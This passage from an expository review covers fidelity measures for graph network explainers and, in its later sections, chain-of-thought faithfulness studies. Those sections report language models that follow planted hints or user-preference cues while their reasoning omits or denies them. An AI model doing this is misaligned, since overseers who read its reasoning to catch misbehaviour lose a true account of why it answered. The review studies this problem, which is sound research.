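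The researchers deleted some of the motif's edges and added some of the graph's other edges, setting each share to 0, 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent. They generated ten random candidates for each of the 36 combinations. In the 30-edge graph with a five-edge ring, deleting 30 percent of the ring's edges and adding 10 percent of the others would on average remove 1.5 edges and add 2.5, for an edit distance of 4.

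For each percentage of added edges, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between a fidelity score and the edit distance, then averaged the six results. The ideal correlation is −1 for Fidelity+, which should fall as the distance grows, and 1 for Fidelity−, which should rise. The repaired scores are the researchers' own versions of these two scores.

| Network and dataset | Fidelity+, ordinary | Fidelity+, repaired | Fidelity−, ordinary | Fidelity−, repaired |
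|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Tree-Cycles | 0.229 | −0.990 | −0.210 | 0.990 |
| GCN, Tree-Grid | 0.095 | −1.000 | 0.457 | 1.000 |
| GCN, BA-2Motifs | −0.924 | −1.000 | 0.819 | 1.000 |
| GCN, Mutagenicity | −0.190 | −1.000 | −0.276 | 1.000 |
| GIN, Tree-Cycles | 0.200 | −1.000 | −0.229 | 1.000 |
| GIN, Tree-Grid | 1.000 | 1.000 | −1.000 | −0.993 |
| GIN, BA-2Motifs | −0.838 | −1.000 | 0.905 | 1.000 |
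| GIN, Mutagenicity | −1.000 | −1.000 | 0.886 | 1.000 |

Ordinary Fidelity+ and ordinary Fidelity− each had the wrong sign in four of the eight cases. Both did fairly well on BA-2Motifs, so the single graph from that dataset on which a deliberately wrong explanation outscored the motif was less typical than it might seem. Even so, when the candidate explanations for the GCN on BA-2Motifs contained no added edges, Fidelity+ was highest for those missing half the motif.

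Each correlation holds the percentage of added edges fixed, so the test measures whether a score responds to missing motif edges, but not whether it responds to added irrelevant ones. Zheng and colleagues chose this design because fidelity doesn't account for the size of an explanation, and they say their repair doesn't remove this limitation.

### Removing a little at a time

The repair keeps the altered graph close to the original. To calculate the repaired Fidelity+, a researcher does the following:

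1. Choose a random tenth of the explanation's edges.
2. Delete them from the full graph and record how far the probability of the class falls.
3. Repeat this 50 times with new random choices and average the results.

For the repaired Fidelity−, the researcher keeps the whole explanation, deletes a random tenth of the edges outside it, and again averages the fall. The researcher can adjust the fractions. Deleting the whole explanation, or everything outside it, gives the ordinary scores, while deleting nothing gives every explanation a score of 0.

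This helps with the network that outputs "ring" only when a graph has both a ring and at least ten edges. Suppose each eligible edge of the 30-edge graph has a 10 percent chance of deletion. If the explanation is the five-edge ring, the repaired Fidelity+ is the chance that at least one ring edge is deleted, which is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 0.41. The repaired Fidelity− is 0, because the ring stays whole and the graph stays large enough. The table gives Fidelity+ minus Fidelity− for the same four explanations as before.

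| Edges named | Ordinary | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| The five ring edges | 0 | 0.41 |
| The ring and five filler edges | 1 | 0.41 |
| Three ring edges and two filler edges | 0 | 0.08 |
| None | −1 | −0.41 |

The ring now scores better than the explanation that misses two of the ring's edges. But it scores the same as the explanation that is half filler, because deleting a filler edge doesn't affect the output.

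The repair also reversed the result on the single BA-2Motifs graph. The repaired Fidelity+ was 0.169 for the motif and 0.009 for the wrong explanation, and the repaired Fidelity− was 0.002 for the motif and 0.103 for the wrong explanation. To check that the altered graphs resembled the originals, Zheng and colleagues used a second network to compress each graph to two numbers. Motifs alone and graphs without their motifs fell in different regions from the original graphs, while graphs that had lost only a tenth of the relevant edges fell among them. The repaired scores took about 4 to 17 times as long to calculate as the ordinary ones, but this was only about five minutes for the GCN on the molecules.

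The fraction of the explanation deleted matters a good deal. For the GCN on Tree-Cycles, the correlation for the repaired Fidelity+ became positive, which is the wrong sign, once the researchers deleted more than 20 percent. Someone who knows the true explanation can see where this happens, but anyone else would have to rely on indirect checks, such as whether the altered graphs still resemble the originals.

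The repaired score can also be low for a correct explanation when the network has several sufficient reasons for its output, because small deletions rarely disrupt all of them at once. Suppose a graph contains two separate rings, either of which is enough for the output, and an explanation correctly names both. Ordinary Fidelity+ is 1, because deleting both rings changes the output. If each edge instead has a 10 percent chance of deletion, both rings lose an edge only 17 percent of the time, so the repaired score is 0.17.

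### The assumption behind the answer key

The near-perfect correlations show that the repaired scores follow the planted motif, but the scores follow the network's reasons only if the network used that motif. Zheng and colleagues say they can "safely assume" it did because the networks classify well. But DT+GNN classified three of these datasets with rules that didn't require the whole motif, so accuracy alone doesn't establish that a network used it.

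For the GIN trained on Tree-Grid, every fidelity score, ordinary or repaired, ranked the explanations almost exactly backwards. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the GIN may have generalized poorly because its design is meant for classifying whole graphs rather than nodes. Yet its test accuracy was 0.97, compared with 0.94 for the GCN, whose explanations the repaired scores ranked perfectly. The GIN may instead have relied on something other than the full grid. If so, the backwards ranking could reflect an incorrect answer key rather than faulty scores, and the test cannot distinguish the two.

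The molecules raise the same question. For one molecule, Zheng and colleagues compared the chemical answer key with an explanation ten edits away from it:

| Score | Answer key | Altered explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Fidelity+ | 0.619 | 0.697 |
| Ordinary Fidelity− | 0.627 | −0.030 |
| Repaired Fidelity+ | 0.092 | 0.056 |
| Repaired Fidelity− | 0.303 | 0.352 |

The altered explanation does much better than the answer key on the ordinary scores, and the answer key does slightly better on the repaired ones. Zheng and colleagues count this as a success for the repair. But their two networks were only 81 and 82 percent accurate on these molecules, so they may not have relied on the reasons a chemist would give. Keeping only the altered explanation preserved the output, and deleting it lowered the score sharply, so it is at least a serious candidate for the model rationale. If it was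 the model rationale, the ordinary scores ranked the two explanations correctly and the repaired scores did not.

Zheng and colleagues also found that AUC against the motif tracked edit distance perfectly, and they take this to verify that AUC measures correctness. But both measures compare an explanation with the same motif, so they would agree regardless of what the network had learned.

A corruption test can validate a fidelity score only to the extent that the known explanation matches the model's own rationale. Researchers could remove most of the doubt by running the test on a classifier whose rationale they had verified, such as one that Zhou and colleagues trained on random labels to rely on watermarks. They would corrupt a map of the watermark's region and check which fidelity scores fell.

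### Retraining after removal

Other repairs change the model. In ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), which Hooker and colleagues introduced for image classifiers, researchers take every training and test image and remove the pixels that an explainer ranks highest. They then train a new network on the damaged images and measure its accuracy. The damaged images are no longer out of distribution, because the new network has trained on images like them. If accuracy still falls, the missing pixels must have carried information about the label that the new network couldn't get from the rest.

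*GInX-Eval* adapts this method to graphs. It removes the top-ranked 10 percent of edges, then 20 percent, and so on up to 90 percent. At each step it fine-tunes the original network on the reduced graphs instead of retraining it from scratch. The GInX score is 1 minus the resulting test accuracy, so a higher score is better for the explainer. A companion score, EdgeRank, gives more weight to accuracy lost in the early steps. If accuracy falls by 0.5, EdgeRank is 0.5 when the whole fall happens at the first step and 0.1 when it happens at the ninth.

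*GInX-Eval* begins its argument for retraining with strange results from an ordinary fidelity score, which is computed by keeping only the explanation. Random importance scores ranked first on BA-2Motifs. On MNISTbin, a dataset of handwritten digits turned into graphs, the inverse of the known explanation scored best. The paper attributes these results to out-of-distribution inputs, but size probably contributed. The researchers scored these baselines at full size, and the known explanation covers about 24 percent of the edges in MNISTbin, so its inverse covers the other 76 percent. Keeping that much of a graph will often preserve the output.

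The GInX score passed a simple corruption test on BA-HouseGrid, where one class contains grids and the other contains houses. Without fine-tuning, accuracy fell whether the researchers removed edges in the true key's order, in random order, or in the inverted key's order. With fine-tuning, accuracy fell sharply after they removed the first 10 percent of edges in the true key's order. It began to fall after 20 percent in random order, and it didn't fall in the inverted order.

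The results on the other datasets are harder to interpret. Except on Benzene, removing random edges reduced accuracy about as much as removing the edges in the answer key. *GInX-Eval* concludes that Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, Occlusion, RCExplainer and PGExplainer are no better than random. That conclusion is harsh, given that the answer key was hardly better than random in the same test. Random removal is also more destructive than it sounds. If each edge has a 30 percent chance of removal, a five-edge ring stays intact in only 17 percent of graphs.

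The conclusion about Integrated Gradients also fits poorly with Fontanesi and colleagues' finding that the method recovered the motif perfectly for their GIN on BA-2Motifs. The two teams trained different networks, so both results could be right, but neither supports a general ranking.

### A different model

The main objection to retraining is that it evaluates a different model from the one being explained. Suppose a classifier recognizes pictures of birds by the sky behind them, and an explanation correctly highlights the sky. If researchers remove the sky from every picture and retrain, the new classifier learns to use the birds themselves, so its accuracy stays high and the correct explanation gets a poor score. An explanation that wrongly highlights the bird gets the same score, because the retrained classifier can still use the sky. Only an explanation that highlights both will score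 well, even though the original classifier ignored the bird.

*GInX-Eval* acknowledges part of this problem when it warns that accuracy may not fall until every edge in a correlated set is removed. Its own results suggest that such redundancy is common. After the researchers randomly removed half the edges from MUTAG's molecules, the fine-tuned network was still 85 percent accurate. This is useful to know about the dataset, but the network made its original predictions from complete molecules. Retraining measures how much information about the label remains in the data, so it is better suited to checking a task rationale than a model rationale.

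A retrained network can also learn the class from the pattern of missing pixels, as Rong and colleagues (2022) pointed out. If an explainer removes exactly the dog from every picture of a dog, the new network can learn to recognize dog-shaped holes. Graphs have a similar problem when researchers set an edge's weight to zero instead of deleting the edge. *GInX-Eval* found that zeroing the weights lowered accuracy only about a tenth as much as deletion did, apparently because the network could still learn from the masked edges, and it therefore recommends deletion.

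### Fine-tuning on random masks

In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) propose a compromise between leaving the model unchanged and retraining it for each explainer. They copy the model and fine-tune the copy on inputs with random parts missing, without using any explainer. They then calculate the repaired scores on the copy, never removing more of an input than was removed during fine-tuning. Suppose an image has 1,000 pixels and the copy was trained with up to 100 missing. If an explanation includes 500 pixels, removing half of them would mean removing 250, which is over the limit, so the researchers remove only 100. The same copy works for every explainer, and because the missing parts are chosen at random, their locations don't reveal the class.

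*F-Fidelity* includes a corruption test that replaces more and more of an established explainer's output with noise, on the assumption that each addition makes the explanation worse. The test doesn't use known explanations. The table gives the correlation between the noise level and each method's version of Fidelity+ for an image classifier, where −1 is ideal. The scores cover explanations from 5 to 95 percent of the image.

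| Dataset and starting explainer | Ordinary | ROAR | Repaired | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

F-Fidelity was the best or joint best in every row, though it was far from perfect for Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100. The methods' versions of Fidelity− all ranked the noise levels perfectly on these images. But on sensor readings from a boiler, where the ideal correlation is 1, their correlations were 0.22 for the ordinary score, 0.36 for ROAR, 0.53 for the repaired score and 0.86 for F-Fidelity.

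On text, the ordinary scores did about as well as F-Fidelity. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to language classifiers' tolerance of missing words. They sensibly recommend first measuring how much a model's accuracy falls when random parts of its inputs are missing, which is easy to do, and using F-Fidelity only if the fall is large.

Checking that a fidelity score falls as noise is added to an explanation is safer in one respect than using a planted motif, because it doesn't assume that the model learned the task as intended. However, it assumes that the starting explanation is accurate. If a classifier uses the sky and the starting explanation highlights the bird, noise will move some of the highlighting onto the sky and make the explanation more accurate. A score that correctly rose would fail the test. Random noise is also easy to detect, so passing the test is little evidence that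 a score can distinguish a correct explanation from one that is neat and plausible but false.

The fine-tuned copy may also differ from the original. Training with random parts of the image missing rewards a network for learning other cues it can use when one is missing, so a copy of the sky classifier may learn to use the bird too. The change is probably smaller than under ROAR, because no part is missing every time.

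### Finding the size of an explanation

*F-Fidelity* also describes a way to find the size of an explanation, which ordinary fidelity scores don't measure. Suppose only five of an input's 30 parts matter, all equally, and an explainer ranks those five first. The researcher randomly removes 60 percent of the parts named in the explanation, but never more than three. The table shows how many important parts are removed on average.

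| Parts named | Parts removed | Important parts removed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 30 | 3 | 0.5 |

The damage peaks when the explanation has the correct size of five. Beyond that size, unimportant parts take up some of the three removals. Zheng and colleagues prove more generally that the score rises until the explanation includes all of the most influential parts, and eventually falls as the explanation grows further. If the limit on removals is higher, the theorem may not cover a range of sizes in between.

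In this example, an explanation that names the whole input no longer gets the best score, which is an improvement on ordinary Fidelity+. But the proof requires the explainer to rank the parts correctly by Shapley values, so the method can find the right size for an explanation only when the ranking is already correct. The proof also assumes that the fine-tuned copy gives the true probability of the label for any masked input. That probability is a property of the task, and the original model may give a different one.

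### What each repair changes

RDT-Fidelity, the score from *ZORRO*, measures how often the output stays the same when random values replace the unselected features and the model is left unchanged. In the example that tests whether four numbers add up to at least zero, suppose each replacement is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The empty explanation then preserves the output in 11 of 16 cases, for a score of 0.69. This is more accurate than the perfect score it gets when zeros replace the numbers, but it could still mislead anyone who doesn't know the baseline. The random values may also form combinations that were absent from the model's training data.

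| Score | What happens to the input | What happens to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fidelity | The explanation, or everything else, disappears | Nothing |
| Repaired fidelity | A small random part of either disappears | Nothing |
| RDT-Fidelity | Random values replace the unselected features | Nothing |
| F-Fidelity | A random part disappears, up to a fixed limit | One fine-tuned copy serves for all explainers |
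| *GInX-Eval* | The top-ranked edges disappear | Fine-tuning for each explainer and removal level |
| ROAR | The top-ranked pixels disappear | A new network for each explainer |

A good repaired score means that small changes to the named parts affect the original model more than small changes elsewhere. A good RDT-Fidelity score means that the named features usually determine the output, whatever values the other features take. A good GInX-Eval or ROAR score means that a network can't easily learn the task without the named parts. F-Fidelity falls in between because it tests a copy of the model trained to tolerate missing parts. Only scores computed on the unchanged model bear directly on why that model gave its output.

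### Stars that networks misclassify

Fidelity and accuracy can also conflict when the known explanation seems indisputable. Longa, Azzolin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*, compared twelve explainers on eight types of GNN and six datasets. They measured accuracy, which they call plausibility, as AUROC against the planted motif. For graph classification, they measured fidelity with the equal-weight characterization score, averaging each component over many explanation sizes. They excluded networks with a training accuracy below 95 percent.

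The two measures agreed well on Grid, the simplest dataset, where the network must detect whether a graph contains a grid. Among the best combinations of network and explainer, high fidelity went with high accuracy. The measures also agreed for one class of Grid-House, whose graphs contain both a grid and a house. For the other class, whose graphs contain only one of the two, explanations with high accuracy had low fidelity and vice versa. The explanations with high fidelity included part of the motif and part of the filler. Longa and colleagues attribute this to networks that detect one class and output the other by default.

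The clash was clearest on a dataset called Stars. Each graph has a random background with one to four stars attached. A star is a central node with several neighbours that connect only to it. Graphs with one star are class 0, those with two are class 1, and those with three or four are class 2. The six types of network that learned the task had test accuracies of at least 0.99. Longa and colleagues then gave these networks the expected explanations, which were one, two, three or four stars with no background. Every network put all four in class 2.

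So for graphs in classes 0 and 1, an explanation that consists of exactly the right stars matches the known explanation perfectly but fails the sufficiency test. Longa and colleagues conclude that the stars alone are not enough to characterize what the networks use.

A hypothetical network shows how this could happen. These networks add up the contributions of all the nodes, because averaging them would have made stars hard to count. Suppose each star adds 10 to the total and the background subtracts 20. The network outputs class 0 if the total is below −5, class 2 if it is above 5, and class 1 otherwise.

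| Stars | Total with background | Class | Total for stars alone | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| 3 | 10 | 2 | 30 | 2 |
| 4 | 20 | 2 | 40 | 2 |

This network counts stars correctly, and the classes differ only in their number of stars, so the answer key is right about why two graphs get different labels. But the network also includes the background in its calculation, so the stars alone lead to the wrong label, as Fidelity− correctly shows. Fidelity+ doesn't settle the matter either, because removing the only star from a class 0 graph lowers the total to −20, and the output is still class 0.

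The repaired Fidelity− would work better on this network. Deleting a tenth of the background would change the background's contribution from −20 to about −18, and every graph would keep its class. Whether it would work on the real networks depends on how they used the background, which can't be determined from their outputs on isolated stars.

### Training an explainer on the score

If a fidelity score reliably measured accuracy, researchers could build an accurate explainer by training it to maximize that score. GNNExplainer already does something similar when it learns a mask that preserves the prediction. But training can also find explanations that score well for the wrong reason. Corruption tests mostly damage explanations at random, so even a perfect correlation between fidelity and accuracy in those tests is little evidence that the score is reliable for the unusual explanations training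 might find.

For the network that needs ten edges, an explainer trained on the ordinary difference between Fidelity+ and Fidelity− would learn to add filler to the ring. If the chemical key was right for Zheng and colleagues' molecule, the same training would favour the wrong explanation, which scored 0.727 against the key's −0.008. Training on the repaired difference would stop rewarding filler but wouldn't penalise it, so the explainer would also need a size limit or a penalty for each edge it included.

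When an explainer is trained on a fidelity score, a high score shows mainly that the training worked. A high score on a different fidelity measure is also limited evidence if both measures react the same way to unfamiliar inputs. A stronger check would be to take a network with a verified rationale, train the explainer on fidelity alone without showing it that rationale, and then measure whether the parts it identifies are the ones the network uses.

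## Language models that explain their own answers

When a language model explains its answer in words, researchers can't compare the explanation with a planted motif edge by edge or pixel by pixel. The explanation may also include causes that aren't part of the input, such as a preference or a remembered fact. Researchers therefore arrange for a particular cause to affect the model's answer, then check whether the model's explanation mentions it.

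Many current models write a passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers search these passages for signs of misbehaviour, which works only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviews what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish and finds that none reports a full set of faithfulness tests. According to the review, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra suggests that its reasoning is less faithful than an earlier model's in some scenarios. Anthropic's tests still find unfaithful reasoning, though less of it in more powerful models. The two companies measure faithfulness differently, so these results don't show whose models are more faithful.

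### Planted hints

The most common test asks a model the same question with and without a hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, applied it to 12 models with published weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions:

1. Ask the question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Pick one of the three wrong options at random and ask again with a hint that favours it.
3. Keep the case only if the answer has changed to the hinted option.
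4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The third step is meant to establish that the hint was part of the model's reasoning. If 100 answers switch to the hinted option and 70 of their chains of thought acknowledge the hint, the faithfulness rate is 70 percent. This rate measures recall for a single known reason. The test does not measure precision, so a chain that acknowledges the hint but adds several invented reasons still counts as fully faithful.

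One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured the option, and another said that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. The other three were an answer key in the question's metadata, a description of what the grading program expected, and a claim that the answer came from unauthorized access to the key. These five hints changed 10,276 answers, and Claude Sonnet 4, another language model, judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of them. The rate was lowest for the earlier conversation, at 35.5 percent, and highest for unauthorized access, at 79.4 percent. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent and were only weakly related to model size.

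The design goes back to Turpin and colleagues (2023). According to Young, they biased prompts by, for example, attributing an answer to an authority, and the models changed their answers but never mentioned the bias in their reasoning. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) introduced the six types of hint that Young adapted, the sixth of which reorders the options. It reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it used 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent.

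Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8 percent, almost twice Anthropic's. Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit, that the judge accepted more kinds of acknowledgement, and that the model may have changed between the studies. A faithfulness rate therefore depends on the hints and the judge as well as the model, which makes comparing rates from different studies risky.

Chance can also distort the rate. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that a language model may answer the same question differently on different runs, and argues that faithfulness tests should account for this. Suppose a model changes its answer to 9 percent of questions when asked again, and is equally likely to choose any of the other three options. It would then switch to the hinted answer in about 3 percent of runs even if the hint had no effect. MiniMax-M2.5, one of the models Young tested, switched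 to the hinted answer in 20.2 percent of runs. At that rate of random change, about one in seven of those switches would be due to chance. In those cases, reasoning that didn't mention the hint would be accurate but would be counted as unfaithful. Young used settings that reduce this variation, but ran each question without a hint only once. Repeating the runs without hints would show how much chance affects the rate.

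### Mentioning a hint and acting on it

A chain of thought can include a professor's opinion and a statement that it is being set aside, yet still end with the professor's answer. The measured rate of acknowledgment depends heavily on whether such cases count. Young also scored the chains with a procedure that accepted certain key phrases as sufficient and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of judges. This procedure gave a rate of 97.3 percent for the professor hint, compared with 53.9 percent from the Sonnet judge, which had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The professor hint had the highest rate of any hint under the key-phrase procedure but the second-lowest under the Sonnet judge.

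Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues…*, build this distinction into their test. They ask models for advice on questions such as a county vote on resettling refugees, and include a cue about the user's views. The cue is either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model has to infer the views. It appears either in the user's message or in a tool return, the text that comes back when a model calls a program such as an email search. A judge then checks whether the reasoning states a decision to tailor the answer to the user, and doesn't count reasoning that only mentions the user's views.

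All 15 models tested, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, stated such a decision less often when the cue was in a tool return than when the same text was in the user's message. They also stated it less often for raw material than for summaries. The gap between messages and tool returns ranged from 0.08 for GLM 5.2 to 0.77 for OLMo 3.1-32B, on a scale from 0 to 1.

To measure how often a cue has an unreported effect, Gema and colleagues multiply the share of answers that follow the cue by the share of those answers whose reasoning doesn't state a decision to follow it. If half the answers follow the cue and 60 percent of those state the decision, the result is 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.20. Telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap on this measure between cues in messages and cues in tool returns by at most 0.07.

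An answer that matches a cue may have another cause. Across the models, 43 to 58 percent of the answers that took a stance matched the cue. Each scenario comes with cues for two opposing sides, so a model that always took the same side would match about half of them by coincidence. In those cases, reasoning that doesn't mention a decision to follow the cue is accurate. Gema and colleagues reduce this problem by counting only cases in which the model took no firm position without a cue. But if models ignore tool returns more often than messages, a larger share of the matches with tool returns will be coincidences, which could account for part of the gap.

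### Reasoning before the answer and explanation after it

Reasoning that a model writes before its answer can help to produce the answer, because the model's earlier text is part of its input as it continues. An explanation written after the answer can't have affected it. The reasoning and the explanation can also differ in what they disclose. Young searched the reasoning and the final answer text separately for words connected with the hint. The table shows these results next to the Sonnet judge's rates for eight of the models.

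| Model | Judge's faithfulness rate | Hint words in reasoning | Hint words in answer text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 89.6% | 1.3% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3% | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1% | 93.8% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
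| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

The evidence is too weak to support Young's conclusion that models recognize the hint's influence and then suppress it in what they show the user. The prompt asked for one answer, and a reply that says only "B" gives no explanation, so it can't give a false one. Asking the models afterwards why they chose their answer would test their explanations directly. Still, the gap between the models' reasoning and their replies shows that someone who reads only the reply will usually miss the hint.

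Another way to test a model's reasoning is to cut the chain of thought short and check whether the answer changes, as Lanham and colleagues (2023) did. If it didn't change, they treated the reasoning as an addition to an answer the model would have given anyway. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) reports that faithfulness, on this measure, rose with model size up to 13 billion parameters and then fell. It questions whether that pattern holds beyond the one model family tested. Larger models may be able to answer more questions without writing out their reasoning. The written reasoning would then be unnecessary, but it could still correctly describe how they reached the answer.

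Davies and Bearman list three ways a chain of thought can be unfaithful. Each needs its own test, because a high score on one test is little evidence about the other two. A model may settle on an answer first and then write a justification, which researchers can detect by planting hints. It may need the extra computation that writing allows, even though the words don't describe that computation. Researchers test for this by altering the reasoning and checking whether performance drops as expected. A model may also encode information in its choice of words, in which case paraphrasing the reasoning while keeping its apparent meaning should lower performance.

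### Omissions and falsehoods

An explanation that leaves out a hint may be incomplete without being false. Suppose a model is undecided between B and C, with good grounds for each, and chooses B because a professor favours it. If it then states its grounds for B, its account of how it reached the answer may be true but omit the deciding factor. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) also argues, in its full title, that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Jacovi and Goldberg's view that every explanation loses information supports this, but omitting the deciding factor is a serious problem for anyone checking the answer.

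Denying that a hint was present is worse than not mentioning it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier work in which models wrote that they saw no hints in a question even though their answers followed one. A faithfulness rate counts denials and omissions the same way, so reporting them separately would be more informative.

How often a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the kind of hint. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. Testing only one kind would have made the model look either almost perfectly faithful or almost completely unfaithful. A model that reports every planted hint may still leave out other reasons for its answers. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found models justifying biased answers to ordinary questions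 without mentioning the bias, and using plainly illogical steps to simplify problems.

### Predicting a model's other answers

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) object that hint tests target weaknesses that disappear as models improve. A model that never follows a bad hint gives the researcher no cases to score. Mayne and colleagues instead measure whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's answers to similar questions.

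In one of their tasks, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. Five other language models then predict its answer for a patient who differs in one or two respects, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

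If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.78, the score is 0.08 ÷ 0.30, or 27 percent. Scores for the 18 models tested, which included versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, ranged from 11 to 37 percent. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger.

Explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer in about 6 to 9 percent of cases for the larger models and 15 percent for the smallest. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it preferred not to intervene. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. A principle of not intervening can't account for both choices. However, the researchers recorded only one answer to each question, so a model that was almost equally likely to give either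 answer could have switched by chance.

This score measures fidelity and has the same weakness as the fidelity of a surrogate model. If older patients in the data usually have higher blood pressure, an explanation that mentions age could improve predictions even though the model used only blood pressure.

### Preferences instilled by training

Researchers can also give a model a set of reasons and ask it to report them. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) did this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in *Self-Interpretability*. They invented 100 characters, each of whom makes one type of decision. Macbeth, for example, chooses between condos that differ in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each attribute has a random weight between −100 and 100, and the character chooses the option with the higher weighted total.

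Suppose Macbeth gives floor area a weight of 80 and ceiling height a weight of −40, and he is choosing between two condos that are otherwise equal. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first condo scores 0.9 for area and 0.8 for height, and the second scores 0.6 and 0.1. The totals are 72 − 32 = 40 and 48 − 4 = 44, so Macbeth chooses the second. The researchers trained the models on 50 such choices for each character but never showed them the weights.

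They then estimated the weights each model had learned from 50 new choices per character. These estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 and 0.87, so the training had largely worked. In separate conversations that didn't include these choices, the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. The table gives the correlation between the reported weights and the weights estimated from the choices.

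| Model and decisions | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, asked about the instilled weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New characters, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| New characters, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The first row rules out common sense as the source of the reports, since the original models couldn't guess random preferences. For the further training, the researchers showed the models the correct weights for half the characters and tested them on the other half, so the improvement can't come from memorizing the answers. Even so, a correlation of 0.74 means the reports account for only about 55 percent of the variation in the weights.

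The last two rows concern characters whose preferences the researchers hadn't instilled, so the models relied on what they already assumed about such people. This case is more useful because nobody chooses most of a model's preferences in advance, but a model can also more easily report its preferences correctly for the wrong reason. A model that has learned that people like large condos may choose large condos and say that size matters, without its report depending on how it makes the choice.

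Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for the instilled preferences. Training a model to choose low ceilings may also have taught it to say that it prefers low ceilings. The statement would be accurate, but the model wouldn't have examined its own decision process to produce it. This matters if the process later changes, because a model that had only learned the statement would keep reporting the old preference. Researchers could test for this by altering the preference inside the network, without training on more examples, and checking whether the report changes too.

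### Interpretability results as the answer key

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) use experiments on the model itself to determine the correct explanations. They ask what kind of text activates an internal feature, how the output changes when activations from another input replace the original ones (the operation researchers use to test circuits), and how the answer changes when the prompt no longer includes a hint. An automated procedure answers each question, and the researchers train a model to give the same answers in words.

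For the last two questions, they explained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in three ways. The table shows how often each explainer's whole answer was correct.

| Explainer | Replaced activations | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained to explain | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to explain | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The untrained model predicted in only 8.6 percent of cases that removing the hint would change its answer, although the researchers had chosen questions so that it would in about half. Training clearly helped, and more so when the explainer was a copy of the model it was explaining. Li, Guo and colleagues conclude that a model has privileged access to its own workings.

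The explainer, a copy of Qwen3-8B, may predict what Qwen3-8B would answer without the hint simply by working through the question again, much as a person might. Its prediction could then be correct without any access to the calculation behind the original answer. Training also makes the explainer slightly different from the model it describes, which stays fixed.

The keys also have limits. The removed-hint key records whether deleting part of the input changes the answer, which is what the label version of Fidelity+ measures. The feature key consists of automatically generated labels, some of them poor. Llama-3.1-8B's descriptions of its own features predicted when those features were active slightly better than the labels did (45.1 versus 43.3), so an explainer that disagrees with a label may be right.

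### Testing the measures with edited models

Researchers have proposed many faithfulness scores for written explanations. Testing these scores requires pairs of explanations, one known to be true of the model and one known to be false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, create such pairs by editing what a model treats as fact. For example, they edit one copy of a model to treat Rihanna as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both copies should answer no when asked whether Rihanna is a singer, but for different reasons. "Rihanna is a researcher" is then a faithful explanation for the first copy and an unfaithful one for the second. The researchers write the explanations themselves, so the two statements differ only in the edited fact.

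A score passes if it rates the faithful explanation above the unfaithful one, and guessing would succeed half the time. Zaman and Srivastava tested seven scores:

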